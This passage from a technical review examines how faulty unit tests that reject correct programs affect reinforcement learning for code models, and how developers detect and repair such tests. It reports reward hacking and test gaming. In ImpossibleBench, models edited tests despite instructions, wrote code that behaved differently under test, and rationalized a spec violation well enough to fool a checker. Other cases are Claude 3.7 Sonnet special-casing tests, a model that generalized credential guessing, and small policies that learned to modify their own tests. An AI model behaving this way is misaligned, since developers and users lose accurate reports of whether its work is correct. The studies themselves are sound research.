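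One of their objections is that some of the supposedly wrong labels in earlier work were correct. They rechecked a mathematics dataset that another team had treated as 100% incorrect, and removed 16.4% of it because those labels were correct. This weakens the claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong labels. It does not affect the result of Plesner and colleagues, who injected errors into test results at rates they chose.

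Zhu and Kang also object to experiments that flip rewards at random, because real verifiers usually follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes. This objection limits what Plesner and colleagues can claim. Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to reconcile the two papers, pointing out that Plesner and colleagues studied random flips while Zhu and Kang studied wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

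The structure of the errors explains part of the disagreement, but the error rate matters too. Zhu and Kang's policy, trained with wrong answer keys for 10% of the problems, lost 1.5 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points when they reversed 10% of groups, with a confidence interval that includes 1.5, so the two papers hardly conflict at that rate. The large losses on Text2SQL came from a dataset in which most of the problems had errors.

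At high rates, persistent errors can do less harm than random ones. When Plesner and colleagues reversed half of all groups at random, the final score fell by 53.5 points. When half of Zhu and Kang's problems had permanently wrong keys, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 3%. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the theory also predicts that random errors do more harm at this rate. Random reversals at 50% reduce J to zero on every problem, so the policy can't learn from any of them. Permanently wrong keys on half of the problems leave J at 1 on the rest, so the policy can still learn from those.

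Persistent test errors cause harm that more training cannot remove, but they affect fewer problems than random errors with the same average rate. The total harm depends on what behavior the policy learns from the faulty problems and whether that behavior generalizes to other problems.

Neither paper settles the question for false negatives in code. Plesner and colleagues injected equal rates of both errors in their main experiment, and wrong reference answers also produce both. The SWE-Gym comparison comes closest because its audit selected tasks by whether their tests reject correct fixes, though false positives remained common in the audited set. In that comparison, 28% of the tasks were faulty, compared with 62% in the Text2SQL sample, yet the policy still missed about two-thirds of the possible gain. The shortfall was 2.5 points, in runs of 80 steps with a single base model. If the training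 was meant to achieve that gain, it would be hard to defend calling those tests good enough.

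## What policies learn when only some correct programs are accepted

A test that accepts some correct programs and rejects others rewards style as well as correctness. GRPO uses only the combined score, so training can push the policy towards whatever style the tests accept. The harm depends on how the accepted and rejected styles differ. Printing an extra zero is harmless, but a policy may also stop using a useful algorithm or stop following the task statement.

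### How one style takes over

In the averaging task, the test expects `0.50` and rejects `0.5`. Suppose a policy writes eight programs. Two print the correct average with two decimals (style A), four print it with one decimal (style B), and two compute the wrong average.

The table compares the faulty test with an accurate one that accepts both styles. The "push" columns come from the bandit model that Rad and colleagues use. In this model, each approach to the problem has a score that sets its probability, and an update changes that score in proportion to the approach's share of the group times its advantage.

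| Programs | Advantage, accurate test | Advantage, faulty test | Push, accurate test | Push, faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in style A | +0.58 | +1.73 | +0.14 | +0.43 |
| 4 in style B | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| 2 wrong | −1.73 | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.14 |

With the faulty test, a style B program gets the same advantage as a wrong one. The policy writes style B programs twice as often as wrong ones, so style B as a whole gets twice the downward push. Wrong programs get only a third of the downward push they would get with a correct test. As training continues, the policy comes to write mostly style A.

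Variety would also shrink with the accurate test. Both correct styles would have the same advantage, but style B would get the larger push because it is more common, so its lead would grow. In Rad and colleagues' model, the correct approach with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the others, a result they call "winner takes all". They also cite findings that RLVR mainly raises success on the first attempt and may shrink the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. A policy that settles on one style is therefore weak evidence of a faulty test. In this example, the fault changes the winner from style B to style A.

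For style A to take over, the policy must also write it occasionally. If 1% of its programs are in style A, about one in 13 groups of eight programs contains at least one. A program that is the only one in its group to pass gets a large positive advantage, so even a rare style can spread quickly once it is sampled. If the policy never writes style A, every program gets zero reward. In the bandit model, training cannot raise the probability of an approach that starts at zero.

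When tests accept only some correct programs, a policy still learns to write correct ones, because programs get no reward for style alone. A program that prints the wrong average fails even if it prints two decimal places. The policy therefore has to learn the accepted style and the task together, which takes longer.

### Conventions, lost variety and contradictions

The averaging test enforces a harmless convention, since a policy loses nothing of value by always printing two decimals. Adapting to such conventions works best when the tests are consistent. If half of the tasks require `0.50` and the other half require `0.5`, and the statements don't say which, no single format passes both. The policy can then only memorise which format each training task requires, which does not help with a new task.

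Tests that accept only some correct programs can also teach a policy to avoid useful techniques. Suppose several tests require a function to return a list and reject an equally valid generator, which produces the same values one at a time. The policy learns to return lists. It may then fail a later task with too much data to hold in memory, where a generator would have worked. Chen and colleagues hypothesize the same kind of loss, in which faulty tests make a policy abandon correct algorithms.

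Such a loss can become hard to reverse. If the policy writes generators half of the time, 99.6% of groups of eight samples contain at least one, but if training has reduced their share to 1%, fewer than 8% do. On a task that only a generator can solve, almost every group would then receive only zero rewards, and GRPO would rarely have a success to reinforce.

A test that contradicts the task, like the leap-year test, is more serious. A program passes only if it repeats the test's mistake, so training rewards the policy for departing from the specification.

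Gupta and Joshi write that false negatives remove learning signal rather than reward wrong behaviour. This is true of the averaging test, but a contradictory test also rewards wrong behaviour once a program matches its mistake. Nobody can tell from the scores which case applies, because of the limit Moya and colleagues proved.

From such a test, the policy could learn just that 1900 was a leap year, or it could learn a broader lesson, to guess what the test writer had in mind and follow that guess over the task statement. The broader lesson would do more damage because it could affect tasks with sound tests. Some faults make the two lessons hard to tell apart. In the `Sample.app` case from the audits, scanners that followed the instruction literally failed, while a scanner based on a correct guess about the tests would have passed.

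### Rejecting a format or a language

The most direct experiment on selection among correct answers uses arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each training run had 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions. Because a computer can check every answer exactly, the researchers could track the oracle reward and the false negative rate throughout. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an accurate verifier.

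They then made the verifier reject correct answers that had a particular feature. One rule rejected any correct answer containing the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula, which was the most common formatting pattern under clean training. The opposite rule rejected correct answers without that mark. For comparison, other runs rejected correct answers at random. After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times. These are the shares of correct answers:

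| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |

In three of the four runs with a format rule, final accuracy was within about half a point of clean training. The policy first stopped using the rejected format, then received accurate rewards and caught up. A policy can't avoid random errors by changing its format, which may be why OLMo did much worse with 50% random rejections than with a ban on its usual format.

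The exception is OLMo under the rule that required the formula mark, which ended 8.9 points below clean training. Egashira and colleagues classify the effect of format rules as a delay, meaning that accuracy lags behind the clean run's but eventually reaches a similar level. This run had not caught up after 500 steps, and we can't tell from the table whether more training would close the gap.

A more extreme rule rejected every correct answer that langdetect, a language identification program, classified as English. The FNR began close to 100%, yet both models recovered after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept writing English but padded its answers with repeated words until langdetect misidentified the language.

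Even with an FNR near 100%, the policy needs only a few accepted answers to begin adapting. If 1% of answers were both correct and accepted, each step of 256 answers would contain two or three. The same rule applied to every question, so a habit that worked on one worked on all the others.

"Recovery" here refers only to the final number. The oracle reward does not depend on the answer's language or padding, so OLMo's cluttered text counts as full success. A user who asked in English would be worse off with either model than with one trained on accurate rewards. The same could happen with code if a policy learned to write awkward but correct programs to pass a strict test and researchers measured only correctness.

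Egashira and colleagues saw similar delays with Dr. GRPO and another variant, SAPO, with an instruction-tuned model, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that they trained for 250 steps.

Results became less predictable when the researchers added false positives. A rule that rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly" left both models on a plateau, with 64.3% of answers correct for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. The researchers then combined this rule with the one against English, rejecting correct English answers even if they contained "Certainly". This only delayed Qwen's learning, because its Chinese answers seldom included the word, but OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely. Adding the false negatives therefore helped Qwen and hurt OLMo because the two models had learned to avoid English in different ways.

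Egashira and colleagues caution that no such escape exists when a verifier rejects every answer in a domain. The same problem arises on a single coding task if its expected answer is wrong, at least for a policy that never reproduces the mistake.

They leave tests on code to future work, and their arithmetic task makes recovery easier in two ways. First, the rule is the same for every question, whereas faults in test suites differ from task to task. Learning to print two decimals helps with every test that demands two decimals, but it doesn't help a policy predict that pyreverse's tests import a function called `get_annotation`. Second, an arithmetic question has one right answer, so a policy that changes its format doesn't lose a useful method of solving later questions. The experiment is good evidence about how policies respond to harmless conventions, but it provides little evidence about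 whether they lose useful algorithms and none about tests that contradict the task.

### Evaluations with impossible coding tasks

The best evidence on contradictory tests in code comes from evaluations of finished models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests to conflict with the task for 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

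Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed one expected value. For example, one problem asks how many integers between 10 and 20 are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds another that contradicts it. For the repository tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original solution or an empty patch could pass.

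A one-off alteration closely resembles a wrong expected output in a training set. Every program that follows the task fails, so Zhong and colleagues count each pass as cheating. They told the models to put the specification first, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test.

GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models changed the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running. In general, more capable models passed more of the impossible repository tasks.

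These rates depended heavily on what the models could see and what the researchers had told them:

- **Instructions.** On conflicting contest problems, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 1% to 92%. On conflicting repository tasks, the change was smaller, from 54% to 66%.
- **Repeated attempts.** Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average rate on conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%.
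- **A way out.** When models could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Access to tests.** When models could not see the tests, the rate fell almost to zero.

The result for hidden tests matters most for reinforcement learning, because developers usually hide the tests that determine the reward. A policy without access to a wrong expected answer will rarely match it. Most contradictory tests should then produce all-zero groups, which waste computation but don't reinforce wrong answers.

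A few programs did pass the hidden tests, and Zhong and colleagues say most of these seemed to anticipate tests of behavior the task didn't require. In training, GRPO would reward such hedging. This can happen with real tests, as it did when the SWE-Gym rollout earned a reward by changing a second function not mentioned in the issue.

Departures from the task can also be hard to recognise. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop software from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The model wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. A second language model that was checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Across the repository tasks, such checkers caught only 42–65% of the programs that passed the altered tests.

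Later models have lower rates on a different set of impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's description of a model and its safety test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against such behaviour. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5% respectively. The problems were separate from Mythos Preview's training environments.

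Evaluations like these measure what a model does when the tests are wrong, but they don't show why it does so, because no model was trained on the altered tasks as part of the study. A model might game contradictory tests because faulty tests rewarded this in training, because weak tests did, or because it was told to make the tests pass and took the instruction too literally.

### What developers saw during training

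Developers' reports on training give more direct evidence about causes, but little detail. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem. It usually did this after several failed attempts to solve the problem properly, particularly when tests had conflicting requirements or it could not find a complete solution.

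Anthropic attributes the habit to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, meaning the model found ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. User testing missed the behaviour because it was rare in ordinary use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic reduced it before release.

This links special-casing to training on code, but not to false negatives. Special-casing can earn a reward even when every expected answer is right, if there are too few tests to expose it. The system card doesn't report how many training tasks had contradictory tests, or whether special-casing was more common on those tasks.

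A later case shows that a habit learned from faulty rewards can spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that some computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in computer-use tasks that were not part of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use training tasks and removed the affected ones from future runs. It also reports that the model successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

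The fault in those tasks was a false positive, and the tasks did not involve writing programs to pass tests. The case still makes the broad lesson from contradictory tests more plausible, because a policy rewarded for the wrong behaviour on some tasks went on to behave similarly on others.

### Does scarce reward lead to gaming?

False negatives might also encourage gaming indirectly. If honest solutions seldom earn a reward, a policy that can manipulate the tests has more to gain from doing so.

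Suppose a GRPO group contains seven correct programs and one that games the tests. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, but if faulty tests reject the seven correct programs, only the one that games the tests gets a positive advantage.

Random false negatives have a weaker version of the same effect. With an FNR of 20%, a correct program receives an average reward of 0.8, while a program that reliably games the tests receives 1. In the two-option model from the theory section, an FPR of 1 makes J equal to −FNR, which is negative for any positive FNR. Errors that would otherwise only slow learning therefore favour gaming in the long run. This effect is very weak while gaming is rare, because the learning equation contains the square of the probability of gaming. It disappears if the policy has no reliable way to game the tests.

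The closest experiment is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The experiment deliberately let the models modify the test code but did not tell them to do so.

At first, both models often tried to change the tests, but most attempts failed. After about 10 steps they switched to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to changing the tests, this time successfully, and this behavior came to dominate training. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence with five random seeds for each model.

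Two experiments tested the role of scarce reward. The first used easier problems. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to gaming, while the 3-billion-parameter model returned to gaming but also solved fewer of them. The second experiment limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As the limit fell from 50 to 10, both models returned to gaming sooner.

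The limit is a better test of the claim than the easier problems because it reduces the reward for honest work without changing the tasks. It resembles a false negative, but surplus correct programs under the limit have no influence on the update, whereas a false negative usually gives a correct program a negative advantage. This might drive the policy away from honest solutions even faster, but Wu and Tang did not test it. Their models were also small, and developers normally prevent a policy from modifying the tests that determine its reward.

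Other evidence is consistent with the claim but weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly special-cased tests after repeated failures, and models in *ImpossibleBench* gamed tests somewhat more often when they could retry. In both cases the model was responding to failures within one task, which is different from a policy changing over many updates. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that gaming returns most easily when legitimate reward is scarce, but they cite only Wu and Tang's experiment.

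In *ImpossibleBench*, models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. This doesn't refute the claim, because an honest program fails every impossible task, however easy the original was. But it shows that scarce reward is not enough to cause gaming, since the model must also understand the task and its code well enough to make the tests pass.

The missing evidence is a training comparison on code that changes only the false negatives. Researchers would train copies of one policy on the same problems, with the same access to the tests. One copy would have accurate tests. Another would have tests that randomly reject some correct programs but accept no additional wrong ones, which would isolate the effect of scarce reward. A third would have tests with wrong expected answers, so that departing from the task could also earn reward directly. The researchers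 would then count how often each policy games the tests on new tasks, both sound and impossible. The SWE-Gym runs by Zhang and colleagues provide part of this comparison, since they compare faulty tasks with audited ones, but benchmark scores don't measure whether a policy has become more inclined to game its tests.

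## Trials of repair: finding and fixing the faulty tests

Developers can prevent many of these effects by fixing faulty tests before training starts, if they can find them. Some ways of finding them take far more resources than others.

### Four checks in order of cost

The fastest check is to run each reference solution on its own tests. Chen and colleagues needed about nine minutes to test 1,024 programs with 64 parallel processes. At that speed, checking 10,000 reference solutions would take about an hour and a half.

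Running the tests on other programs known to be correct takes longer, but it can expose faults that the reference solution misses. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark of test-writing ability, uses ten correct human solutions to each contest problem and requires all ten to give identical outputs. It also excludes problems with several valid answers, since correct programs can disagree on them.

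If no such programs exist, strong language models can write them. The developer then looks for tests that many independent solutions fail with the same output. On the leap-year task, for example, most strong models would return 365 where the test expects 366. This check assumes that correct programs produce identical outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways, an assumption stated in *UCoder* (2025), which trains code models without answer keys.

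The assumption fails when a task has many valid answers. If a test stores one of a thousand valid orderings, correct programs will fail it with different outputs, just as wrong programs would. Comparing outputs also can't detect a test that imports a function the task description doesn't mention, because the programs fail before they produce any output.

The remaining cases go to a person, or to a model that reads the task statement alongside the test. Human review is slow. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that Dan and colleagues spent 404 engineer-hours on SWE-Bench Pro, repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. At the same rate, averaged over all 731 tasks, a training set of 10,000 problems would take more than 5,500 hours.

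### How much agreement proves

Suppose a check flags a test when strong solutions agree on an output different from the one the test expects. Suppose also that 5% of tests are faulty, and that the check flags 60% of the faulty tests and 1% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 tests, it flags 300 of the 500 faulty tests and 95 of the 9,500 sound ones. A flagged test therefore has a 76% chance of being faulty (300 out of 395), and the check misses 200 faulty tests.

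The 1% matters a great deal, because sound tests are so much more numerous. It rises when models share mistakes:

| Sound tests on which solutions agree on the same wrong output | Chance that a flagged test is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 3% | 51% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 24% |

The 1% figure may be optimistic. *X-Coder* sampled 500 tasks from a verified version of TACO and kept 20 tests for each. It had DeepSeek's R1-0528 write eight solutions per task and took the majority output on each test as the answer. Assuming the stored answers were right, the majority output was wrong on 5.27% of tests. Requiring near-unanimous agreement should reduce such errors but would also catch fewer faulty tests.

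*UniCode* (2025), a system for generating coding benchmarks, addresses shared mistakes by letting only solutions that have passed a stress test vote on the answer. This reduced the rate of failures in which several models shared a logical flaw from 18.7% to 5.2%.

Using different models should help too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that two agents built on the same model share training data and biases, so they may make the same mistakes even if neither sees the other's work. Eight solutions from one model are therefore weaker evidence than eight from unrelated models.

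Models probably make the same mistake most often when they all overlook a difficult edge case. Correct tests of such cases are especially useful for training, so a developer who automatically deleted every flagged test would lose some of the best ones. Agreement among models is a good reason to read a task, but it doesn't prove that the test is wrong.

### DMC-Optim: a limit on rejected solutions

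Human solutions are stronger evidence, as long as they are correct. Researchers at Meta used them to build DMC-Optim, the dataset in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They started with 3,928 CodeContests problems that had both correct and incorrect Python solutions, and tried to add tests that would catch more of the incorrect ones.

A language model wrote programs that generate test inputs, but it did not supply the expected outputs. The researchers ran up to ten human solutions on each batch of 15 inputs and kept the batch only if at least two solutions produced matching outputs for all 15.

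This check was not enough. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests cut the share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, but they also cut the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed from almost 100% to 90%. A supposedly correct solution might fail because it has a bug that the original tests missed, because the new test is invalid, or because the problem has several valid answers.

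The researchers removed a new test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave the wrong output. They limited how many tests these rules could remove from one problem. They dropped a problem if its remaining tests still rejected more than 25% of its correct solutions or passed more than 5% of its incorrect ones.

The researchers inspected some problems by hand. The percentages below are from before they removed any tests:

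| Problem | Incorrect solutions accepted, before and after new tests | Correct solutions accepted after new tests | What the inspection found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9%, 0% | 98.3% | The three rejected solutions had bugs | Kept |
| 20 | 0%, 0% | 92.7% | The rejected solutions had bugs | Kept |
| 77 | 20.3%, 3.0% | 80.5% | A hard problem with details the old tests missed | Kept |
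| 97 | 27.6%, 0% | 48.0% | An input broke the task's rules | Dropped |
| 88 | 2.0%, 0% | 18.2% | Most correct solutions failed even after test removal | Dropped |
| 67 | 5.3%, 0% | 11.8% | Large inputs made correct solutions time out | Dropped |

Filtering left 3,061 problems, 22% fewer than before. The 25% limit is a compromise because a lower one would remove more bad tests but also problems like number 77, where strict tests are most useful.

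The procedure can also hide its own false negatives. A solution that fails the filtered tests loses its "correct" label, so the tests in the finished dataset appear to reject no correct solutions, even if some relabelled solutions were right. The inspections support the relabelling on problems 103 and 20, but the researchers could inspect only a small part of the data.

The effect on training is unclear. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.5% of held-out DMC-Optim problems after training with the original tests, and 46.9% after training with the added correctness and speed tests. By the researchers' noise estimates, training noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 2 points between two single runs on this benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, however, the model trained with the original tests did slightly better, at 44.2% against 42.1%. Part of the gain on DMC-Optim may therefore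 come from training and evaluating with the same kind of tests.

### HardTests: fewer errors of both kinds

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems with new tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote test inputs, programs that generate more inputs, and a program that checks whether each input is valid. The researchers then ran up to eight human solutions to each problem and accepted the outputs as expected answers if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

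They compared the new tests with those of TACO and CodeContests on programs whose correctness they knew from official tests or verdicts. They report recall, the share of correct programs that pass, so the FNR is 1 minus recall. These are the resulting false-negative rates, averaged over four levels of difficulty:

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
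| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 11.0% | 3.5% |
| People | 19.2% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

HardTests also had higher precision than TACO on the models' programs, meaning that a larger share of the programs it accepted were correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, precision was 79.2% with HardTests and 61.0% with TACO. On human submissions, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO, at 79.1% compared with 81.5%.

Stricter tests don't have to reject many more correct programs. With only the simple inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, precision on the Qwen programs was 42.4%. Adding the generated inputs, some of which target likely mistakes, raised precision to 79.2% and lowered recall by 0.6 points.

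He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with each set of tests, using GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. They then evaluated the models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training tests | Solved on first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the same work, concludes from the drop with TACO that bad rewards are worse than no reinforcement learning. That drop amounts to fewer than two problems out of 105. The gap between the two trained models is eight problems when each is allowed ten attempts, which is more convincing.

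This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from removing false negatives, because HardTests both accepts more correct programs and accepts fewer incorrect ones. To separate the effects, researchers could fix TACO's invalid inputs and wrong outputs without adding harder tests, then train on the repaired tests.

### Repairs that create new false negatives

Adding model-written tests to catch wrong programs can create new false negatives if nobody runs the tests on a correct program. Rajan studied SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted wrong patches. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests to reject those patches, and an execution gate ran each new test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch.

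Rajan examined six such tests, and each had a concrete bug, like a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. The 61.9% figure comes from only 11 tasks and one test-writing model, so it may not apply to newer models, but the gate adds little enough overhead to use with any of them.

Running a repair is a more reliable check than asking a model whether it works. Without the gate, a model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks with weak tests, but execution confirmed only one. Execution could check 19 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 5 were right. With the gate, 26 of 42 were right, and in the other 16 the test accepted both the reference patch and the wrong one.

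Rajan later required each new test, when run, to accept the reference patch and reject the wrong one. This method produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in training data from SWE-smith, a set of repository tasks with artificial bugs.

Even these tests might reject other correct patches. In one part of the SWE-smith audit, 169 patches behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the issue. A model reviewer judged 60 of them wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in details such as ordering or formatting, and 15 followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A test that required the reference's exact behaviour on those inputs would pass the gate and still reject acceptable patches.

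### Training the test writer

Another approach is to train a model to write better tests while it, or a second model, learns to program. Two such methods, UTRL and CURE, differ in what they use to check new tests.

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents UTRL, which trains a test-writing model and a code-writing model against each other. The method discards as invalid any test that the reference solution fails. The test-writing model's reward combines the share of the code-writing model's solutions that fail at least one remaining test with a reward for writing valid tests. The code-writing model's reward is the fraction of valid tests that its solution passes.

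The programmer solved 15.3% of TACO's evaluation tasks after training with UTRL's tests, compared with 15.9% after training with the dataset's own tests and less than 12% with tests from GPT-4o. Discarding invalid tests may explain part of UTRL's advantage over GPT-4o, but UTRL's tests may also have been better at catching wrong programs.

UTRL's reward also encourages the writer to create false negatives. It counts every solution that fails a valid test as a detected fault, without checking whether the solution is wrong. On the shortest-path task, a test that expects `A B D` accepts the reference solution but rejects a correct program that prints `A C D`, and the writer earns a reward for the rejection. As the programmer improves, more of its solutions are correct, so tests like this can earn the writer more reward.

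*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, in which one model writes both solutions and tests. CURE checks each new test against several solutions, counting a solution as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the dataset. A new test that accepts every correct solution earns a point for each wrong one it rejects. If it rejects even one correct solution, it instead loses a point for each wrong one it accepts.

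For example, suppose there are five correct solutions and three wrong ones:

- A test that accepts all five correct solutions and rejects two wrong ones scores +2.
- A test that rejects one correct solution and accepts one wrong one scores −1.
- A test whose expected answer no program produces scores 0.

CURE can therefore discourage a test that rejects a valid alternative, which UTRL can't do because it checks tests against a single reference. But CURE uses the dataset's tests to label programs as correct or wrong. If those tests already reject `A C D`, CURE labels that program as wrong and rewards new tests for rejecting it.

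Wang, Yang and colleagues also prove when many imperfect tests can still rank programs correctly. Their model assumes that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. If *u* is the share of generated tests that are correct, the expected gap between the scores of a correct program and a wrong one is:

gap = u × (1 − P(wrong program passes a correct test)) − (1 − u) × P(wrong program passes a wrong test)

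Suppose 70% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the faulty ones. Correct programs then pass 70% of all tests on average, and wrong programs pass 31%. With enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly score higher than a wrong one. This works only if the reward gives partial credit. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program would pass all 16 tests in a set only 0.3% of the time.

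Shared mistakes can rank wrong programs above correct ones. If only 40% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass half of the correct tests and half of the faulty ones, then correct programs pass 40% of all tests and wrong programs pass 50%, a gap of −0.1. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the programs and the tests, since it may misread the task the same way each time.

UTRL and CURE may be useful for adding tests, but neither is a dependable way to find faults in existing ones, because UTRL relies on the reference solution being correct and CURE on the dataset's tests.

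### Rewrite, accept, explain or drop

The right repair depends on the fault. If the expected answer is wrong, as in the leap-year task, the developer should fix it and rerun every available correct solution. Adding the wrong answer to the task statement would make the statement and the test agree, but it would teach the policy something false.

When a problem has several valid answers, the verifier should accept all of them. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a special comparison function for 25.4% of their problems, for example to ignore the order of items in a set. This lets them keep problems that a text comparison would grade wrongly. But the comparison function can also be faulty, and one that is too lenient replaces false negatives with false positives, so it needs checking on both correct and incorrect outputs.

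Some tests check reasonable requirements that the task statement omits. If other software depends on a function's name, the developer can add the name to the statement and keep the test, as in the successful repair of the moto task. For an arbitrary detail, such as the exact wording of a warning, relaxing the test is usually better. A statement that lists every detail the tests check leaves the policy less to work out and may give away part of the solution.

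Dropping a problem is the quickest fix and carries no risk of a faulty repair. Chen and colleagues relied on it heavily for *AceReason-Nemotron*. They removed interactive problems and problems with several valid answers, incorrect tests or no reference solution. They also removed any problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts.

Removing problems with several valid answers is better than training on them with one stored answer. But if the share of such problems in HardTests is typical, this could remove about a quarter of a contest collection. The policy would also get less practice at tasks such as constructing a path or an ordering.

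### Hard problems that look broken

The rule against unsolved problems has a different drawback, because eight failures, like an all-zero group, can mean that a problem is either broken or hard. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a sound problem in 5% of attempts, it will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, and even at a 20% success rate it will do so 17% of the time.

Suppose 5% of the problems in a collection are impossible because of faulty tests, and another 10% are sound but so hard that the model succeeds in only 5% of attempts. If the model solves everything else at least once, the rule removes all the impossible problems and about two-thirds of the hard ones, so only 43% of the problems it removes are faulty.

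The real proportions could be more favourable. Chen and colleagues applied a similar filter to mathematics, inspected the questions DeepSeek-R1 consistently failed, and found that they were often ambiguous or contained scanning errors. They report no comparable finding for code.

Hard problems can be valuable for training. In another mathematics experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,200 problems that it had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. The model scored 65.9% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 63.3% after training on the full set of 49,000. This result supports keeping hard problems, but not necessarily ones that a much stronger model never solves.

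Excluding problems that DeepSeek-R1 can't solve makes little difference to a weak policy at first. The policy would almost never solve them, so training on them with GRPO would not improve it. But by the end of training, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 61.1% on LiveCodeBench, close to DeepSeek-R1's 65.9%. By then, it might have started to solve some of the excluded problems, and those would have been among the most useful ones left.

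The rule also misses faulty tests that a model sometimes passes. In the SWE-Gym runs, these tests misdirected training more than tasks the model never solved did.

A developer can set unsolved problems aside instead of deleting them, then compare the failed programs. If strong solutions from different models produce the same output, the test is worth checking. If the outputs differ or the programs time out, the problem may be hard, or it may have several valid answers and need a better verifier. Sound but hard problems can return to training once the policy can solve them occasionally.

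## Trials of correction: second verifiers and adjusted updates

Developers can change how training responds to a rejection without repairing the tests. They can have a second verifier recheck the rejected rollouts, adjust the rewards for the tests' estimated error rates, or penalize failures less.

### Rechecking only the rejected rollouts

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small language model that rechecks math answers rejected by a rule-based verifier. The verifier compares the policy's final answer with the answer key, and any answer it accepts receives the reward. For each rejected answer, TinyV takes the problem, the key and the answer as input and outputs "True" or "False". If the output is "True", the answer receives the reward after all.

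To build TinyV, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. Some examples came from real rejections, and others came from a much larger model that rewrote answers in equivalent forms, such as different notation. Large language models supplied the labels. The researchers checked 200 of the real rejections that two models had labelled correct and found one labelling mistake. They also tried a version of TinyV that writes out its analysis before deciding, but it slowed training too much.

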